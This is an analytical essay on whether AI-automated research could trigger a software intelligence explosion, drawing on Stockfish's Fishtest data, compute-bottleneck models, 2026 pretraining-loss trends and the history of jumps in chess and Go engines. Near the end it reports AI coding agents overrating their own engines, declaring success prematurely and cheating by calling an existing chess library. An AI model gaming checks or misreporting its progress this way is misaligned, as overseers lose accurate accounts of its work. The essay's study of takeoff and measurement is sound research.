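Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, E = cA, and the law becomes

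growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more research, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. In Felten's growth equation, which has logarithmic returns, growth slows down.

The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 12 months and λ is 1:

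| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.83 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 3rd | 15.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 5th | 21.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 10th | 43.1 months | 4.2 months |
| All ten | 20.6 years | 6.3 years |

If r is 0.83, efficiency keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would occur within about nine years, so the law would have to stop holding before then.

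How far the two runs diverge depends on λ. With λ at 0.39, the estimate for Stockfish, ten doublings take 13 years when r is 0.83 and about 8 years when r is 1.2. An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but progress can still be very fast for a time if it starts quickly. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month, and software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

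### The estimate from Fishtest

Fishtest is the network of volunteers' computers that tests each proposed change to Stockfish. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the number of tests completed per day as the measure of research effort. For efficiency, they took 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating gains and converted them with the formula

improvement in efficiency = exp(Elo gain / 142.987),

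which counts a gain of 99 points as a doubling.

They then fitted the law of motion, with a random component that allowed for sudden jumps like the one NNUE produced in 2020:

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

At this value of r, doubling Stockfish's efficiency eventually takes about 2.3 times the research effort. The estimate of r is little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out acceleration. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group where the three worked, calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, provided AI research resembles chess programming.

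A simpler method, dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests, gives a much higher r of about 2.4. That calculation is right if both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, but the fitted law implies that they had not. With r at 0.825, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish improved almost three times as fast as that. Under that law, the extra growth came from easier ideas that were running out. The low estimate of r therefore depends on progress having slowed relative to the effort behind it.

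The evidence that tests drove progress at all is statistically significant but not strong. If tests had no effect, a fit this good would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. It gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a version ignoring tests did, which they called a slight advantage.

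Cause and effect could also run the other way, because developers may test more when the research looks promising. If NNUE attracted people to the project by making large gains easy, the fit would attribute to their tests progress that NNUE made possible. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that affects progress only through its effect on effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find anything suitable, and warn that the estimate could be too high or too low.

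### Testing the conversion from Elo to efficiency

The constant 142.987 comes from the Stockfish developers' measurements of what a slightly faster engine gains. In 60-second games, a 1% speedup was worth 1.43 Elo points. In ten-second games it was worth 2.10. For a small speedup of x percent, the conversion formula gives

Elo gain = 142.987 × ln(1 + x/100) ≈ 1.43x,

which is exactly the slope for the longer games. The slope for the shorter games would give a constant of 210, so that a doubling would be worth 146 points instead of 99.

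Multiplying the constant by k divides r by k. Each rating gain then represents a smaller gain in efficiency, so A becomes A^(1/k). Substituting this into the law of motion leaves λ unchanged and multiplies β by k. Raising the constant from 143 to 210 makes k about 1.47, which lowers r from 0.825 to about 0.56 and its standard error to 0.10. That would put r clearly below 1.

Neither constant is right in itself. An engine's rating gain depends on the thinking time and the openings, and so does the value of a speedup, so both must come from the same kind of game. The 60-second games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 show how much this matters. Dividing Stockfish 17's lead (164 points from unbalanced openings, 72 from ordinary ones) by the value of a doubling (39 and 21 points) gives its lead in doublings:

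| | Doubling measured on unbalanced openings | Doubling measured on ordinary openings |
|---|---|---|
| Lead measured on unbalanced openings | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Lead measured on ordinary openings | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The matched figures, 4.2 and 3.3 doublings, agree fairly well, but the mismatched ones differ by a factor of four. The long-game slope is therefore better to use if the rating gains also came from long games.

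It still has a weakness. The developers measured speedups of at most 16% and recommend the slope for those below about 5%, whereas Stockfish's total gain runs to hundreds of points. Since each further doubling adds fewer points, a whole doubling should be worth less than the slope suggests. These are the values of r that follow from different measurements:

| Basis of the conversion | Elo per doubling | r |
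|---|---|---|
| Small speedups, ten-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Small speedups, 60-second games (the published estimate) | 99 | 0.83 |
| An older Stockfish with eight times as long, from 60 seconds | 73 | 1.13 |
| Stockfish 14 with up to eight times as long, from ten seconds | 61 | 1.34 |
| Stockfish 14 with up to eight times as long, from 60 seconds | 39 | 2.1 |

(The Stockfish 14 figures are from games against Stockfish 17 on unbalanced openings.)

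The lower rows show that changing the conversion alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it, a wider range than the standard error suggests. They are not better estimates, because each applies one version's value for a doubling to the engine's whole history.

A single constant also hides changes over time. In the five-second tests, extra thinking time was worth about a third less to Stockfish 15 than to Stockfish 7, so each point gained by a recent version represents more efficiency than a point gained by an old one. Direct measurements of the time an old version needs to match a new one point the same way:

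| Period | Doublings by the formula | Doublings measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13 (2013 to 2021) | 6.4 | 5 |
| Stockfish 14 to 17 (2021 to 2024) | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The first row uses the 631-point gap from the developers' tests and Hippke's 32-fold difference in time, and the second uses ten-second games. Progress slowed from about 0.8 doublings a year to 0.5 according to the formula, but sped up from about 0.6 to more than 0.8 when measured directly. The apparent slowdown pulls the estimate of r below 1, so the fixed constant may partly explain the low estimate. The tests differed between the two periods, and the second period runs past the end of the Fishtest data, which Erdil and colleagues collected in July 2023. A new fit would need a constant that changes with the engine.

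### Tests use computing power

A Fishtest test often takes tens of thousands of games, played on volunteers' machines. The estimate of r therefore describes what happens when the supply of ideas and the computing power to test them grow together. In the argument for an explosion, computing power stays fixed and only the supply of AI researchers grows.

If AI systems proposed ten times as many changes to Stockfish, the changes would queue for the same test machines. A more efficient engine would not shorten the queue, because each game takes as long as its clock allows. The developers could use shorter games, but some changes that help in fast games do not help in slow ones. Small improvements also take many games to confirm, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Halving the first NNUE test's margin of two points would take about 240,000 games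 instead of 60,000.

The number of tests also leaves out other inputs, such as Leela's evaluations and the network design borrowed from shogi. If the true research input grew by more than 23% a year, r is probably lower than 0.825, because the same progress took more effort. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could reasonably count either the people working on leading chess engines or everyone working on game programs. In a young field, the narrower count tends to grow faster because it starts from a smaller number.

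Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, separate the two inputs. In their model, research effort depends on computing power for experiments and on labour, by humans or AI. How much extra labour helps when computing power is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, the model gives these levels of research effort:

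| Amount of labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When the elasticity is below 1, computing power limits research however many researchers there are. In this example, unlimited labour can at most double the research effort.

The condition for accelerating progress changes accordingly:

- With an elasticity above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the original condition that r exceed 1.
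- With an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. If labour and computing have equal shares, Stockfish's figures give 0.196/0.476, or about 0.41, instead of 0.825.
- With an elasticity below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

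One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

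But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

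The second estimate rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which the second method is supposed to measure. Adding the size of the training runs to the calculation also changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if the model was right. The dispute over computing bottlenecks remains open.

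For chess, though, testing on Fishtest is a clear bottleneck. Better judgement about which changes to try could save many tests, but confirming even a good change takes thousands of games when it gains only one or two Elo points.

### Estimates for AI research

Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to four other kinds of software, using the number of people publishing on each subject as the research input:

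| Field | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each relies on a single average rate of progress, which makes it impossible to test whether the law fits. The SAT figure is especially rough because its growth rate combines Fichte and colleagues' finding that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

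With so little data, the estimates are close to what dividing one growth rate by the other would give. Chess is the only software field with enough data to check that shortcut, and there the fuller method gave an r two thirds lower than the shortcut did. More detailed records might lower the estimates for the other fields too. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues estimate r at only about 0.25, but they could not establish from those data that the measured research input had any effect.

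Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the figure for computer vision. Its first report suggested that r for AI software was between 1 and 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for hardware that stops growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out the adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
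| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can take over the research | 1.2 |

The adjustment for new scales of hardware is about the adaptation to bigger computers that Christiano wanted to measure in chess. Forethought settles on a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

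Together, the adjustments lower the starting figure by about a seventh, so starting from Stockfish's 0.825 instead of the vision figure of 1.4 would give about 0.7, on the other side of the threshold. This is not a serious forecast, because the vision figure concerns the compute needed to train a model and the chess figure concerns the compute needed to run a program, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the field chosen at the start. The individual adjustments are also large guesses. For example, Forethought doubles r to allow for more capable models, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5.

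Forethought's model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the true value, progress would slow even with r at 1.2.

These thresholds all apply only if the stock of computers stays fixed. Erdil and colleagues also describe an economy that reinvests its output in capital, where research effort grows along with capital. Growth then accelerates if r plus the percentage by which output rises when capital increases by 1% is greater than 1. If output rises by 0.3%, r needs to exceed only 0.7, and Stockfish's r of 0.825 would be enough.

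### What AI research looked like in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research at the companies that build them, so one can look directly for signs that they are speeding it up. On the input side, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Analysing this report in *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's individual researchers. Like Fishtest's count of tests, the amount of code merged measures activity and not how much each piece of work contributes.

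The most striking evidence on the output side is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on this measure back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

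*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

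An r above 1 would produce acceleration like this, but so could human researchers solving a problem that had held them back. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. The company's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers solved the problem, applied the ideas they had accumulated, and then used computing power already available. Progress would look slow before the change and fast after it even if AI had contributed nothing.

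Epoch AI found that progress on three of four broader measures of capability sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before they answer. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line throughout. Several things changed in those months, including increases in computing power per answer and in the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

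Pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post that also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. These gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

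The reverse has happened since February 2026, when loss began to fall faster while two broad indices of capability stayed on trend. In December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Whether AI progress sped up depends partly on the measure, as it does in chess with Elo and software efficiency. Even an agreed measure of output would not be enough to calculate r, because the loss curve combines the effects of better software and more computing power. The Stockfish estimate at least expresses software gains as reductions in the computing power needed. Estimating r from AI's own record would require data on the computing power used to train each model and a measure of the research effort behind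 it.

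## Whether the records show sudden jumps or a threshold

A threshold in AI progress can mean a break in a trend, like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, or the moment when machines overtake the best people. It can also mean a critical strength of feedback, such as an r of 1, above which each round of self-improvement comes faster than the last. Game ratings can show a jump and roughly when machines passed human level. They provide little evidence about feedback, because people wrote the engines throughout.

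### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once:

size in years = (new rating − rating predicted by the earlier trend) / points gained per year on that trend.

Measuring a jump in years of progress along the trend avoids part of the problem of choosing a rating scale. A four-year jump takes the rating to the level that the trend would have reached four years later. This remains true if we exponentiate the ratings, as long as we also exponentiate the trend line.

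AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to ten or more years of progress in the SSDF's ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none. The largest jump, in 2008, was about 200 points, or four years of progress at 50 points a year. Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list that year, but the SSDF also began using new computers, which added 120 points to the average program's rating. Subtracting those points leaves 80, or 1.6 years of progress, for the new version of Rybka.

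Grace checked this against the CCRL and CEGT lists, whose testers had not changed their hardware. Both showed a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, but the SSDF's was roughly 120 points larger. Rybka 3 was a real advance, but the new computers probably account for more than half of the SSDF's jump. Rybka had already taken the lead in 2006 without a jump big enough for AI Impacts to single out. Ratings barely rose for several years after 2008, so Rybka 3 seems to have brought forward gains that would have come anyway if the trend had continued.

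### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search changed Go programs more than Rybka changed chess programs, but a jump in the ratings is hard to find. In 2006, the year Coulom described the method, his program Crazy Stone won the Computer Olympiad on the small 9×9 board, while GNU Go, which used older methods, won on the full board. MoGo won the full-board event with the new method in 2007.

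By 2015 Crazy Stone was ranked 6 dan on the KGS server and GNU Go 5 kyu, ten ranks lower. Ten ranks in nine years is close to the rate of one stone a year that Grace found over three decades. The method may have kept programs improving when the older approach had little room left for improvement, but on these figures it did not raise them far above the trend.

A jump of two or three stones could still be missing from the record. The Ing Cup's handicap challenges ended in 2000, and the steady series of KGS ranks begins in 2009, so neither covers the years when the new method arrived.

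### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the strongest candidate for a large jump in any of the three games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later. DeepMind rated the October version at 3,144 and Crazy Stone, its strongest rival among programs, at 1,929. The size of this lead in years depends on how one measures earlier progress:

| Measure of earlier progress | Gain per year | AlphaGo's lead in years |
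|---|---|---|
| Trend found by Thompson and colleagues | 84 Elo | 14 |
| One stone a year, at 100 Elo per stone | 100 Elo | 12 |
| From GNU Go in 2006 to Crazy Stone in 2015, on DeepMind's scale | 166 Elo | 7 |
| Handicap stones | 1 stone | 6 |

The last row comes from games in which AlphaGo, running on a single machine, gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points. Without a handicap, the single-machine version was about 1,000 points ahead, so the four stones reduced its lead by about 800 points, or 200 per stone. At that rate, the full lead of 1,200 points is equivalent to six stones.

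AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, a result too lopsided to measure its lead well, so the handicap games are probably the best guide to the size of that lead. On that basis, AlphaGo's jump was larger than Rybka's, but whether it passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark depends on the scale used to measure it.

More computing power explains part of AlphaGo's 1,200-point lead. The cluster that beat Fan Hui was about 210 points stronger than a single machine. The single machine also had graphics processors, which do far more arithmetic than the ordinary processors its rivals used. If these gave AlphaGo a hundred times as much computing power, they would add about 490 points at the historical rate of 246 points per tenfold increase. Together, the cluster and the graphics processors would account for about 700 of the 1,200 points. This division is rough because Crazy Stone could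 not have used the graphics processors. AlphaGo's neural networks made that hardware useful for Go, so the new method and the extra computing power arrived together.

DeepMind also put in far more effort than its competitors. Its AlphaGo paper had 20 authors, whereas one or two people wrote most of the competing programs. Some of the jump therefore reflects a sudden rise in investment, when a well-funded company entered a field of hobbyists and small academic groups. Such a rise is less likely to produce a jump in a field that already attracts heavy spending.

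Progress also stayed fast after the first jump. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 in October 2017 was another 2,000 points higher, a gain that would take 20 years at 100 points a year. Much of that rating comes from games between versions of AlphaGo, which probably exaggerates the gain, but the gain still suggests a steeper trend as well as a single jump.

### AlphaZero

In chess, AlphaZero's 100-point lead over Stockfish 8 in 2017 equals only two years of progress at the historical rate. Stockfish 8 was by then a year old. Stockfish 9 came out less than two months after DeepMind announced the result, and in the developers' later tests it was about 50 points stronger than Stockfish 8, half of AlphaZero's lead. The hardware and memory settings also favoured AlphaZero.

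AlphaZero's 400-point lead over Elmo in shogi was more impressive, but without a yearly trend for shogi engines, nobody can convert it into years of progress. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 70 points. AlphaZero was remarkable because one method worked in three games with so little human knowledge, which a rating in a single game can't measure.

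AlphaZero's approach did not gain a lasting lead over the older one in chess either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, the open-source engine based on AlphaZero. The two are much closer on CCRL's Fischer random list, so the exact gap means little. Stockfish caught up partly by adopting a neural network.

### Passing human level

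Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The paper rates the first complete program, from 1957, at about 800, which is typical of a beginner. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851 and the 2882 Carlsen later reached. By July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558.

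These figures imply a gain of 43 points a year before programs passed the best humans and 47 a year afterwards. Progress neither stalled nor took off once there were no better human players to learn from. The first rate is uncertain, because the rating of 800 comes from a graph whose author gave no source. If the 1957 program's rating was really 1200, the upper end of common estimates for the period, the rate before 2006 falls to 35 points a year. The later rate also includes the effect of the SSDF's hardware changes.

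The best-known marker of human level came earlier, in Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov. Kasparov lost the opening game in 1996 but won the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM upgraded the machine, and it won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. AI Impacts cautions that this win does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, puts Deep Blue's rating at 2700 and Kasparov's at just under 2800. If half the games are draws, a player rated 100 points lower still wins a six-game match about one time in eleven.

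Deep Blue was also a special-purpose machine, while the SSDF tested programs on ordinary computers. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. The history site *Chess & Artificial Intelligence* treats the 2006 match as the effective end of top-level matches between people and machines. By match results, programs took about a decade to overtake the best human players.

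### How a steady rise produces a sudden change of winner

Someone who follows only the matches against the champion will see a sharper change than the ratings show. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year, the champion's strength stays the same, and half of all games are draws:

| Program's rating relative to the champion's | Year | Expected score per game | Chance of winning 6 games | Chance of winning 24 games |
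|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lower | 0 | 36% | 9% | 1% |
| Equal | 2 | 50% | 39% | 44% |
| 100 higher | 4 | 64% | 77% | 97% |

(The chances at equal ratings are below 50% because a match can end level.)

Within four years, the program's chance of winning a long match rises from near zero to near certainty, even though its rating rises at a constant rate. The change is more abrupt in longer matches because luck matters less.

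The best players are also close together compared with the whole human range. A program gaining 50 rating points a year would take about 42 years to go from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's 2882, but only two years to cover the last 100 points. It can therefore improve for decades without threatening a champion and then overtake all the leading players within a few years. This matters a great deal to the champion, and to anyone who would hire a machine only if it beat the best person, but it is not evidence that progress has sped up.

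In Go, both effects occurred together. A large jump took programs through the top of the human range in months, so AlphaGo seemed more sudden than either effect would have by itself. It was not a complete surprise, though. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, forecasters on the prediction site Good Judgment Open gave it a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

Training can also have a threshold at the low end of the scale. In Hex, networks played no better than chance until they had received a minimum amount of training.

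### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single AI system might "foom", their word for improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. AlphaGo Zero reopened the debate, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side.

He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result, reaching a superhuman level after three days of self-play. As he understood Hanson's view, the need to acquire such knowledge piece by piece in every field would prevent an AI from improving rapidly. Hanson had also expected capable systems to need many specialised parts from many companies, which would stop one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from a single laboratory and was simpler than the previous AlphaGo, using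 one network instead of two.

Yudkowsky's strongest point is how fast Go programs improved. In two years, they went from never having beaten a professional on even terms to being far stronger than any human, and people did all the redesigning. If a better design can produce gains that fast without recursive self-improvement, a fast takeoff does not require self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything from playing itself, but people had the same rules and the same opportunity, and they took centuries to develop their skill.

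Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of the many simple, general tools in computer science that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is harder than finding any one tool. He therefore thought one more tool was little evidence about whether a few of them would be enough for everything. He considered the complexity of broadly capable systems better evidence, with the human brain as the main example so far.

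Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson fully answers the other. Yudkowsky showed that a laboratory can make a large, fast gain with a simple design, at least where the rules are known and games take few resources to play. Hanson doesn't dispute this but denies that it generalises, which makes his position hard to test with any single success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and AlphaGo was one such innovation, though only in a single game.

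Later developments in Go support Hanson's view that leads do not last. DeepMind published its method, and within a year Facebook's ELF OpenGo was beating leading professionals. KataGo then surpassed ELF OpenGo with a fiftieth of the computing power. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

Evidence from outside games has increasingly supported Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. Language models handle a wide range of tasks with one general design, and so come much closer to the breadth that Hanson asked for. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was surprised by how little complexity such systems needed. But he concluded that AI might stay for some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, since it could reach them without self-improvement.

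### Engines do not write engines

Chess engines do not write their successors, so chess could not have shown a takeoff caused by feedback, even if self-improving AI would produce one. Yudkowsky and Hanson would both expect roughly steady progress while people did all the research, so decades of steady progress in chess do not favour either view.

That situation began to change when language models became able to write code. The clearest measured contribution to a leading engine is small. In *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*, a 2025 TalkChess thread, the programmer Jost Triller described scripts that had a language model propose changes to Stockfish and then tested them. Of roughly 500 proposals, a few had passed Fishtest's short test by July. In August one passed the long test, with 82,891 wins, 81,995 losses and 156,126 draws. It took those 321,012 games to confirm a gain of about one Elo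 point. By comparison, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, and its announcement attributes that gain to changes to the network and its training, without mentioning AI-written code.

Language models have done much better at building engines from scratch. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) presents an engine that Anthropic's Claude wrote in about a week. Hogarth estimated its strength at around 3200 on CCRL's blitz scale from 640 games against rated opponents. By Hogarth's account, Claude suggested most of the technical choices, while Hogarth set goals, ran the training and decided which results to trust. A later version gained about 190 points. The methods were all standard, so the engine shows that AI can quickly reproduce decades of published work, but not that it can extend that work.

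Agents left more to themselves did worse, partly because they misjudged their own progress. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 engines in 17 programming languages, without giving the agents any chess knowledge. The best reached 1900 to 2100. The agents rated their own engines 200 to 1,100 points too high, because they played too few games at time limits too short for a proper search. They used these ratings to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop, so they tended to declare success too early. They also cheated on a few engines by having them call an existing chess library. Any self-improving system would face the same measurement problem, since it can build only on gains it measures correctly.

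*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models for the harder task of discovering methods that work across many games. In chess, the resulting programs scored 0% against Stockfish at a medium skill setting with only 20,000 nodes per move.

The largest measured gain came on a machine that modern programmers had neglected. Carlini asked language models to adapt Stockfish to a 200 MHz Pentium Pro from the mid-1990s. A plain conversion was rated 2496 at one second per move. After the models adjusted its algorithms and tuned it to the processor, its rating rose 350 points to 2846. The models also added later ideas to the 1996 version of Crafty, which raised its rating on the old machine from 1999 to 2718. The unmodified Crafty reached 2614 on a modern computer, so three decades of new ideas raised its rating slightly more than three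 decades of hardware improvements did, although the margins of error on these ratings run from 34 to 97 points.

Carlini estimates that the tuned Stockfish would play at about 3300 on the Pentium with normal match time, about 1,000 points above the best engines that ran on home computers in 1996. If someone had released it then, the record would show 20 years of progress in a single jump. Programmers of the time could not have trained its neural network, but the estimate shows that the smoothness of the record depends on ideas having arrived one at a time. If researchers had produced the same ideas much faster, ratings would have risen much more steeply on the same hardware.

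Even an AI that wrote the best chess engine would not have improved itself, because a better chess engine does not make the AI a better programmer. Agents that work on AI models come closer to self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a tool called autoresearch to have an agent improve a model trained on company data. The agent ran 37 experiments overnight and improved the model's performance by 19%. Because that model was separate from the agent, the improvement did not make the agent better at research.
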